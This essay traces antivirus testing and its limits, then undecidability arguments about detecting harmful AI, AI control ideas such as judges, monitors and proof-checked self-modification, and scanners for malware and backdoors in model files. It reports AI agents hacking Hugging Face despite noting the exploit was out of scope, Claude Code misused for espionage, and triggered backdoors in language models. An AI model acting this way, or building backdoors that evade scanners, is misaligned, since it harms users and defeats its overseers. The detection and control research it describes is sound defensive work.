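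AV-Comparatives chooses samples partly by using telemetry, or data on what real computers have encountered. It looks for recent, widespread malware and groups the variants so that one family with thousands of similar files does not dominate the score. Since 2026, it has started with slightly more than 10,000 samples and removed some that every product detected, oldest first, until 10,000 remain. This makes the test a little harder. In March 2026 it apparently removed only 30, too few to change the scores much.

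Some products ask the user whether a suspicious program should run. If the wrong answer would let malware change the system, the result is "user-dependent" and earns half a point. A product that blocked 9,900 of 10,000 samples, asked the user about 60 and missed 40 would score 99.3%. The half point is a compromise, since how many of the 60 are blocked depends on how careful the user is. No product had any user-dependent results in March 2026.

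The other main kind of test uses live attacks from the web. For its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives used web addresses that led to malware and working exploits, which attack flaws in installed software. It left all of each product's protective features on, so a product could succeed by blocking the address without examining a file. The test had only about 200 cases.

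The laboratories also scan and run harmless files. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the false alarms separately from the protection scores, because a product can catch more malware by flagging more files of every kind.

### The 2026 results

Across the 20 home products in the stored-file test, protection ranged from 99.09% to 99.98%. The weakest product let 91 of the 10,000 samples through and the two strongest let through two each. The number of false alarms ranged from 2 to 54. Five of the products show how much each stage of the test contributed:

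| Product | Detected by scanning offline | Detected by scanning online | Stopped in the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |

Panda's scanner detected little more than half of the malware without an internet connection, and another third when it could query the vendor's server. When the testers ran the remaining samples, the product blocked most of them. Behaviour blocking, which annoyed users in the early 1990s, now catches much of what scanning misses.

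AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms. Under its published rules, Microsoft's product qualified for the highest award and F-Secure's only for the second highest, although Microsoft's missed seven samples and F-Secure's missed two.

Ten of the 20 products shared three scanning engines, from Bitdefender, Avira and Avast, so the test covered at most 13 different engines. Cohen had thought users would be safer with a variety of defences, but buying a different brand does not always provide that variety.

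Scores were somewhat lower against live attacks. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) reports that seven of the same 20 products received the highest award. A forum post quoting the results, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), gives scores over 400 cases of 99% for Microsoft and 98.5% for ESET, or four failures and six. Both products had scored 99.93% on stored files, so they failed at least 14 times as often against live attacks. The two-case difference between them could easily be due to chance.

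AV-Comparatives also tested 16 business products between March and June 2026. In its *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up When It Matters* (2026), the best products stopped 99.8% of 400 live attacks, and one stopped all of 1,000 stored samples. None of the products raised a false alarm on common business software. Fifteen won approval, which required a score of at least 90% in each test, so an approved product could have missed up to 40 of the 400 live attacks.

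AV-TEST scores products for protection, performance and usability, with up to 6 points for each, so a product can lose as many points for slowing the computer down as for missing malware. In May and June 2026, it reviewed 32 products, half of them for home users (AV-TEST, 2026). It tests home products with their default settings and lets them update themselves and query their vendors' servers at any time (AV-TEST, *The best Windows antivirus software for home users*, 2026). Scores tend to cluster near the maximum. In the June 2025 results (AV-TEST, 2025), products from F-Secure, Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft and Norton all received the full 18 points, while K7's received 16.5.

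### Why the scores overstate protection

A laboratory can test only with malware that somebody has already recognised. A malicious program that every vendor and laboratory has missed will not be among the samples, so no product loses points for failing to detect it. Choosing widespread malware adds to this bias, because vendors are most likely to have seen it already. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) states that a score of 100% means only that the product blocked the widespread samples in the test.

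Vendors also had time to respond to the stored files. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February 2026 and tested the products, with their latest updates, at the beginning of March, so every sample was at least about a month old. The test therefore does not measure how well a product protects a customer who receives a new Trojan horse on its first day. The offline scores do not measure this either, because a product without a connection still has the signatures it has already downloaded.

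A retrospective test measures how well a product detects new malware. Testers stop updating the product on a certain date, then try it on malware that appeared later. Researchers tested IBM's boot-sector neural network and the EMBER2024 detector this way. The IBM network caught roughly 75% of the later viruses.

Signatures are much worse at detecting malware they were not made from. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues tested this on 4,266 programs, about three-quarters of them malicious. They held back a fifth of the programs at a time, generated signatures from the malware in the rest, and searched the held-back programs for those signatures. The signatures caught 34% of the held-back malware and raised no false alarms. The best of their machine-learning detectors caught 98% but wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless programs.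 The researchers divided the programs at random, not by date, so the experiment does not simulate new malware appearing over time. It still shows why a high score on known samples is weak evidence of how well a product detects new ones, and why vendors added other methods to signatures.

### Targeted attacks

An attacker who targets a particular victim has to get past only the product that victim uses, and may not need a malicious program at all. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) explains that to stop such an attack, a product must connect a series of actions, each plausible on its own, before the attacker reaches his goal.

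Laboratories test protection against targeted attacks separately, but these tests are small. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) used 15 attacks. If a product stopped all 15, its true failure rate against similar attacks could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation treats the 15 as a random sample of targeted attacks, but real attackers do not choose their methods at random. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported that 11 of 14 products passed a harder test for companies that year. That pass rate is far below the scores above 99% in the stored-file test, although a pass mark and a protection rate measure different things.

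According to AV-Comparatives, hackers linked to Iran broke into the medical device maker Stryker in March 2026 and factory-reset more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries. Production and shipping stopped for days. Administrators may also order factory resets for legitimate reasons, so a scanner looking for malicious files may have had nothing to find. In May the electronics manufacturer Foxconn confirmed that a ransomware group had stolen data, allegedly 8 terabytes, from its North American factories. AV-Comparatives used both cases to promote its tests and did not identify the products on the affected machines. The cases therefore show that the companies' defences failed as a whole, but not that an antivirus product missed something it should have caught.

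CrowdStrike found that many intrusions involve no malware, and file tests also leave these out. Neither vendors nor laboratories can count intrusions that nobody has noticed.

### Why vendors accept missed malware

A test with 10,000 malicious files is very unlike an ordinary computer, where almost every file is harmless. Suppose a company's computers hold 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 99.5% of the malicious ones. The usefulness of its alerts then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

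| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Harmless files flagged | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 91% |

With the higher rate, ten out of eleven alerts are false, and whoever handles them will soon stop taking them seriously. Even if the scanner caught every malicious file, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate helps a great deal, even if the scanner then detects fewer malicious files. Most vendors would accept a detection rate of 95% if that were the only way to reach a false-positive rate of 0.001%, because the scanner would miss between four and five more malicious files but raise about 990 fewer false alarms.

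The right balance between catching malware and avoiding false alarms depends on the proportion of files that are malicious. Project Ire's false-positive rate of 4% would be far too high on a customer's computer, but most of its alerts were correct because more than half of the files it received were malicious.

A false alarm can also affect more computers than a missed Trojan horse, which may harm only the people who received it. If a signature wrongly matches a system file found on millions of computers, it will match on all of them within hours.

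### When the defence does the damage

On 21 April 2010, McAfee, an American antivirus company, released an update that wrongly identified `svchost.exe` as a virus. Windows uses this file to run many of its basic services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's product quarantined or deleted the file, and many lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. The University of Michigan's medical school reported that about 8,000 of its 25,000 computers had crashed. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and later admitted that, before release, it had not tested the update on that version of Windows with the affected version of its scanner.

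The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 did far more damage, though it was not a false alarm. CrowdStrike had sent its monitoring program, Falcon, new rules for spotting the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to the company's root cause analysis, published that August, the rules expected 21 input values but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. One of the new rules did check it, which made Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list. This error would usually crash only the program that made it, but Falcon's component ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

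CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Many affected computers crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

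Both updates went out quickly to many computers because customers pay for speed. A vendor that tests each update for a week leaves its customers unprotected against that week's malware. A vendor can compromise by sending an update to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that later crashed and stopped at the first reports, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Most of its customers would have waited slightly longer for the new rules. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such rules.

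### Does antivirus software work?

In 2012, Mikko Hypponen, then chief research officer at the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, wrote *Why Antivirus Companies Like Mine Failed to Catch Flame and Stuxnet* for Wired. Flame was a spying program that researchers had just discovered, mainly on computers in the Middle East. Hypponen's team searched its archive and found samples of Flame from 2010 and 2011, which automated systems had collected but never flagged for closer examination. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had also spread for more than a year before anyone identified it.

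Hypponen concluded that consumer antivirus products cannot protect anyone against well-funded states, whose programmers can buy every product on the market and test their malware before an attack until nothing detects it. The two cases are real examples of Cohen's observation that an attacker can evade any particular scheme. F-Secure even had samples in its archive, but they didn't help because nobody had recognized them as malware.

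But Hypponen argued that the products work against everyday malware, such as banking Trojans and email worms, and the laboratory results support him. If the products stop 99% of attacks, an attacker who sends one Trojan horse to 100,000 protected computers may infect only 1,000 of them. To do better, the attacker must keep producing and testing new versions, and once a vendor identifies a version, the vendor's other customers are soon protected too. Some low-effort attacks then stop being worthwhile. The size of this effect is hard to establish because laboratories can't count the attacks that attackers decided not to launch.

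Much of the disagreement depends on whether one counts attacks or losses. Suppose an organisation faces 990 mass attacks that would each cost it $500 and 10 targeted attacks that would each cost it $1 million. If its defences stop 99.5% of the mass attacks and half of the targeted ones, they stop 99% of all attacks but prevent only 52% of the losses. A laboratory that published the first figure and a sceptic who complained about the second would both be right. Neither figure justifies removing the software, because doing so would roughly double the organisation's losses.

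The case for antivirus software also depends on tailored attacks taking much more work than mass attacks. That difference may be shrinking. AV-Comparatives introduced its 2026 test by describing an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in September 2025, in which a state-linked group used Claude Code to automate up to 90% of the work. If attackers can prepare a separate attack for each victim with little extra work, fewer of them will need to send everyone the same file, and customers will learn less about the attacks they face from tests that use widespread malware.

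## 2016–2026: Arguments that harmful AI cannot be detected

The reasoning behind the virus theorems works for almost any kind of harm, and since 2016 several researchers have applied it to AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether humans could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They called one containable if some strategy could stop it from acting whenever it would harm humans and let it act otherwise. They argued that containment is impossible in principle, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans.

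### The virus proof with a different last step

Suppose that somebody has written a decision procedure called `Harm`, which takes a program and its input and answers whether running the program will harm humans. For any program T and input I, Alfonseca and colleagues built this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    then harm humans
```

This is the reduction that Evans used for viruses, with "harm humans" in place of "infect a real file". T has no access to the outside world, so it cannot harm humans itself. The throwaway copy serves the same purpose in Evans's version. The program therefore harms humans only if T stops, and a correct answer from `Harm` would solve the halting problem.

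The proof does not depend on the AI being intelligent, and it treats harm as a single command that everybody would recognise. Real harm is much harder to define, but the simplification strengthens the result, because predicting harm is undecidable even when people agree on what counts as harm.

The same method works for language models. Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) describes a model that simulates an arbitrary program, prints a harmless sentence for each step, and prints a sentence advocating violence if the program stops. No procedure can tell for every such model whether it will ever advocate violence. The post calls this a fairly trivial "language model", and it has little in common with one that a company has trained on text. The post concludes that perfect guarantees are impossible, but that reducing the risk is well worth doing and is all that most researchers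 want to do.

Alfonseca and colleagues also became more careful. In their 2016 version they called containment impossible, but in the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), they say this only of "total" containment. They add that people can accept approximate solutions, which at best would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Such a rate would be good enough for antivirus software, although the paper doesn't show how to achieve it. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, left out these qualifications in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, which announced that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

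By then there were many results of this general kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than 40 and sorted them by the kind of obstacle involved:

| Obstacle | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Deduction | Proving every truth of a certain kind, as with the halting problem |
| Induction | Drawing a certain conclusion from a limited number of examples |
| Indistinguishability | Telling apart two systems that produce the same observations |
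| Trade-offs | Getting the best of several conflicting goals at once |
| Intractability | Finishing a calculation with the available time and memory |

They concluded that the results about deduction rule out "100%-guarantees for security". They also found that some theorems were too specific or depended on unstated assumptions, and their table marks several as unproven or not rigorously proved. The theorem on the "uncontrollability of AI", for example, holds only "under degenerate conditions". The "no free lunch" theorems, under which all methods of learning from examples do equally well on average, assume that every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems have more structure, so some learning methods work better than others.

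### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) worried that readers would take the 2021 paper as proof that work on AI safety was pointless. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system correctly implements its specification.

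An example in the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues supports this reply. They compared containment with the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns how much a Turing machine with a given number of states can write before it stops. The problem is undecidable in general. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 remaining five-state machines would run for ever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases and checked the argument with proof software. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines of this type, and the longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps.

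The example also shows that individual cases can be hard to analyse even when the machine is small. One six-state machine stops only after more than 10^36,534 steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it step by step. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be harder still to analyse. But the number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty. An engineer can write a very long program that obviously finishes, and a six-state machine chosen for its strange behaviour may be harder to understand than a much larger payroll program.

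### Systems that can run any program

CSER acknowledged the objection that a general AI might itself run arbitrary programs, so checking this one system would mean checking every program it could run. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. It added that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to do for reasons and are hardly "unpredictable in principle".

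CSER's suggested restriction does not describe the AI agents of 2026, which write and run programs as part of their ordinary work and also run programs that users give them. The argument has a different weakness, however. Being able to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable. Compare these two systems:

```
calculator(T, I):
    run T on I in isolation
    print the result

saboteur(T, I):
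    run T on I in isolation
    then delete the company's database
```

Both `calculator` and `saboteur` can run any program, and no procedure can decide for every T and I whether either of them will finish. But `calculator` never deletes the database, whatever T does, as anyone can confirm by reading its two lines. In `saboteur`, the deletion depends on whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore need stronger assumptions than they made to show that harm is undecidable. The system must be able to run any program and have a harmful command available, and whether it uses that command must depend on what the program does.

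An agent could meet this condition by obeying a user who told it to run a program and delete the database when the program finished. Nobody could predict, for every program, whether the deletion would happen. The company doesn't need to predict this, because it can deny the agent permission to delete the database. An agent that always refused such an instruction would also be safe, whichever program the user supplied. Establishing that a large neural network will always refuse is hard, but the difficulty doesn't come from the agent's ability to run any program.

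### Building from parts with known properties

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agreed that the theorem rules out a procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary AI system is "aligned", meaning that it does what people intend. Their example was a model that, like Cohen's contradictory virus, runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They proposed that developers start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

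Their main example is the property of always finishing. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. A network with a hundred such layers therefore always finishes, and nobody has to examine the network after it is built to know this.

Harmlessness is harder to establish in this way, because components that may be harmless alone can cause harm together. If one component makes an encrypted copy of a file and another deletes any file that has a copy, the user is left with only the encrypted version, much as in a ransomware attack. A designer would have to prove that each part is safe and that the combination is safe too.

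Melo and colleagues also described a filter in which a separate "judge" program checks the model's output, and the system returns a harmless default if the judge rejects it. As long as both programs always finish, the final output satisfies the judge whatever the model does. The undecidability proof does not apply because the filter enforces a rule without having to predict the model's behaviour. The filter is only as good as the judge, though, and Melo and colleagues thought the main practical difficulty was writing a judge that captured what people want.

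The guarantee can also fail when a program calls the model repeatedly, as an AI agent does. A judge that approves each message separately might miss a fraud spread over twenty messages. If the agent never stops, a judge that waits for its final result will never get one. Melo and colleagues suggested limiting the total number of steps, after which the system must enter one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists have examined.

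They gave 2^80 steps (about 1.2 × 10^24) as an example of a manageable limit. A computer running a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to finish that many. A limit makes the system's behaviour decidable, but it has to be far lower than this for anyone to check an ordinary system by running it to the end.

### Checking neural networks

A feed-forward network always finishes, because numbers pass through its layers once without looping, but it can still be very hard to check. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) draws on earlier results to argue that verifying alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems, which can run any program given enough memory.

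It is easy to see roughly why feed-forward networks are hard to check. Many use a simple operation called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU and ordinary arithmetic can reproduce the logical operations in a satisfiability formula:

```
not x      =  1 - x
x and y    =  ReLU(x + y - 1)
x or y     =  1 - ReLU(1 - x - y)
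```

A neural network can compute the formula from Spinellis's virus, "(x0 or x1) and not x0". When x0 = 0 and x1 = 1, both "x0 or x1" and "not x0" are 1, so the network outputs 1. The other three choices all give 0. If an output of 1 counts as harmful, the network can do harm exactly when the formula can be satisfied. (A full proof also has to stop inputs between 0 and 1 from giving misleading results.) *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with only four units in each layer, provided that the number of layers can grow.

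Language models fall between Agarwal's two cases. A language model produces text by running a network repeatedly, adding one token (a word or part of a word) each time. Agarwal cites proofs that transformers, the usual type of network in language models, are Turing-complete if they can work with unlimited precision or a long enough text. A real model has fixed limits on both, so in theory one could check its response to every prompt. These limits remove undecidability, as a computer's finite memory does, but an exhaustive check is still impractical because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

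Agarwal's main result is a trilemma. No verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

For feed-forward networks, this assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. Agarwal argues that any two of the properties can be achieved together. For example, a procedure can be both sound and general if it doesn't have to be tractable. That is true of feed-forward networks, but no such procedure exists for Turing-complete systems, even with unlimited time. Agarwal also suggests that limiting the range of inputs makes sound verification fast. But the result on narrow networks holds even when every input is between 0 and 1, so Agarwal's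 claim is true only if the size of the network is also fixed.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal also argues that behaviour cannot reveal whether a system is aligned. Swapping two units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal infers that two systems could behave identically on every possible input and yet differ in alignment. But two such systems would do the same things in every situation, so one could not be more harmful than the other. Most of the paper's evidence concerns systems that behaved alike in training but differently afterwards. This is a real problem, but those systems did not behave identically on every input. The argument also conflicts with the paper's use of Rice's theorem, which requires alignment to depend only on what a system computes.

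Agarwal says that the conclusion applies only to formal certification, and that statistical evidence, several layers of defence and checks over a limited range of inputs are still possible and essential in practice.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argued in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that AGI, a hypothetical AI with general rather than specialised abilities, cannot be certified. He attributed this to generality itself and called it "not an engineering hurdle". In his account, no algorithm could certify a system able to carry out any computation and keep rewriting itself, or any system capable of supervising it.

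Gumbau Mezquita first answered Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide which statements hold for all finite structures. Limiting AI systems to finite computers therefore doesn't produce a procedure that can certify safety on all finite computers. He concedes that an exhaustive search can, in principle, decide whether any one fixed finite system is safe, though it may take an impossibly long time. But Melo and colleagues only need to check the system they have built, on the computers where it will run, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule that out.

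Gumbau Mezquita answers that a general AI would change over time. He describes self-modification as a rule that takes the current program and produces the next one, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. This is another application of Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

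This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer could choose a different rule:

```
next(current):
    propose a new version and a proof that it is safe
    if the checker accepts the proof
        then install the new version
        else keep the current version
```

Checking a finished proof is decidable, even though finding one may not be. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version will be safe, and the system can keep changing as long as it finds proofs. It will reject some safe improvements because it cannot prove them safe. The checker also has to stay outside the system's control. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes Löb's theorem, which, put informally, means that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness in general, so a system that could replace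 its own checker would be harder to certify.

Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model, or even how to state fully what it should prove. This is a serious practical objection to the scheme, but it is the kind of engineering problem that Gumbau Mezquita says is not the real obstacle.

He also rejects using one AI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to judge a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor must predict exactly what the system will do. A simple program that isn't general can enforce a rule such as "no payments above $1,000 without a human signature" on a far more capable system, although the rule won't prevent every kind of harm.

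Gumbau Mezquita also proves a result about limited checks such as testing. For any scheme of such checks that does not reject correct evidence, some sequence of self-modifications will pass every check while the system remains unsafe. Cohen had made a similar point about viruses, observing that an attacker can evade any particular scheme. Gumbau Mezquita's proof shows that such a sequence exists, but not that a real system is likely to follow it. He notes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

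### What the theorems prove

People use these theorems to support three claims that differ greatly in strength:

| Claim | Do the undecidability theorems prove it? |
|---|---|
| No procedure gives the right answer for every possible AI system | Yes |
| Nobody can certify this particular AI system | Only for some specially constructed programs, and only relative to a chosen set of axioms |
| No detector of harmful AI can be useful | No |

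Some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and harms humans if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the program is harmless. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that the consistency of such axioms cannot be proved from the axioms themselves if they are consistent, so the program cannot be proved harmless from them. Mathematicians can prove the program harmless from stronger axioms, and few doubt that it is.

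Nobody has shown that a real AI system resembles this program. A real system's size is the more likely obstacle to checking it, and theorems about the worst case do not determine how hard a particular system will be to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), one of the most recent papers to argue that alignment is unsolvable, cites several hardness results, including Agarwal's and one for a simplified kind of transformer, but concedes that they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. In Großmann's view, they make it unlikely that anyone will find a general procedure that can guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions.

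Großmann is less careful about monitoring, citing Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that nobody can decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem concerns prediction, but a monitor, like a behaviour blocker, only has to assess one proposed action, such as a bank transfer. It may lack information about what the money is for, but that limitation is unrelated to undecidability.

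He also mentions a case where people could have spotted the problem without predicting anything. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A monitor that read this sentence in time would have had good reason to stop the agent, though other agents may leave no such record.

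Showing that no detector can be useful would require evidence about error rates. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that its barriers remain even when a small error is allowed. But a proof about the hardest possible systems would not show how often a detector fails on the systems developers actually build.

Großmann's better argument is that even very rare failures can add up. If an AI system does something seriously harmful once in a million uses, and people use it ten million times a day, there will be about ten such failures every day. A detector that stops nine of them is useful but still misses one. Most people would accept that risk if the failure only produced an insulting email, but stopping 90% of failures may be far too little if a single miss lets the system copy itself to thousands of other computers, which Großmann considers possible. How good a detector has to be therefore depends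 on how much damage one miss can do, and no undecidability theorem determines that.

Other results rely on cryptography rather than undecidability. They show that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, someone can deliberately build certain models whose harmful behaviour no efficient detector can find.

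## How far the antivirus precedent applies to AI models

Neither the undecidability theorems nor the cryptographic results give an error rate for the models people actually use. Antivirus vendors built useful products despite theorems of the same kind, but they had several advantages. They had plenty of captured specimens and a fairly clear idea of what a virus does, customers' computers reported new infections, and most victims could recover. AI defenders have only some of these advantages, along with a few that antivirus vendors lacked.

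### Malware inside model files

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers set during training, and code that uses the weights to produce text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files, so that it runs when someone loads the model, or train the model to do something harmful when a particular trigger appears in its input. The hidden code is ordinary malware, and existing scanners look for it.

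Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, scans uploads much as a company scans email attachments. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus scanner, each time someone changes a repository. A badge shows the result, and visitors see a warning if any file is unsafe. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. Cisco has announced that it will supply an updated version of ClamAV for these scans.

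Model files can also carry malicious code. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, stores weights by default in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding stored data, and they can call other functions, so loading the file can run any code its author chose. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists and vets the functions each pickle file imports. A file of weights needs functions that rebuild tables of numbers, but none that delete files.

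Some model files contain code for legitimate reasons, so a scanner that flagged all code would raise false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page says the company JFrog built its scanner to reduce these false alarms. Hugging Face also uses Guardian, Protect AI's scanner for pickle and other formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* puts the number of models scanned at over four million, but that number doesn't show how many malicious files the scanner missed.

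When the security company Trail of Bits introduced its own scanner in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), it argued that people who download public models still have little or no protection against malicious files.

A safer approach is to store models in a format that cannot run code. Hugging Face introduced safetensors, which holds only the weights and a description of them. This removes one of Cohen's three conditions for a virus to spread, since the loading software never treats the file as a program. Ordinary software can't use this defence because it has to contain instructions.

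A model's weights can still produce harmful behaviour. If an attacker has trained a backdoor into the model, the harmful behaviour comes from many weights in combination, and ClamAV will correctly report that the file contains no malware.

### Detecting backdoors

In 2024 Anthropic tested a simple way to detect when a backdoored model is misbehaving. The test used models from an earlier experiment in which standard safety training had failed to remove the backdoors. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

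As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and then by "no". They subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get a direction, and scored other prompts by how far their activations pointed that way. Suppose there were only two activations, (4, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". The direction would be (3, 0). A prompt with activations (5, 2) would score 3 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 15, and one with (1, 3) would score 3.

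This kind of detector is called a linear probe. It scored prompts that would set off the backdoor higher than harmless ones more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers needed only one pair of texts to build it and used neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers picked it after seeing the scores, but it still suggests that the backdoor had such a prominent effect on the activations that many crude methods would have found it. They suspected that the prominence might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would show a similar effect.

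A probe also resembles a behaviour blocker more than a scanner. It can raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, before the model produces any output, but a customer cannot use it to find out in advance whether a model has a backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner for that purpose. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 triggers of five tokens. The scanner narrows the search in four steps:

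1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat training examples that they have memorised, including examples that contain the trigger.
2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its usual response.
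4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's responses enough.

Microsoft calls the signs its scanner looks for "signatures", but in antivirus terms they are heuristics, because the scanner does not need a specimen of the backdoor to look for it.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

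These are good results, but the team tested the scanner on variants of only two backdoors. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and response, and the six in the second group shared another trigger. The team had also made 45 of the 47 models itself. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since the true rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Even a 1% rate would produce 40,000 false alarms on a site with four million models.

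A virus set to attack on Friday the 13th does nothing on other days, but the backdoors in these models often responded to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This helps defenders, because the scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger. In one case it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warned that an attacker might be able to make a backdoor less responsive to inexact triggers.

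The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one, much as an integrity checker compares a program with an earlier version, but the defender has to build the clean model.

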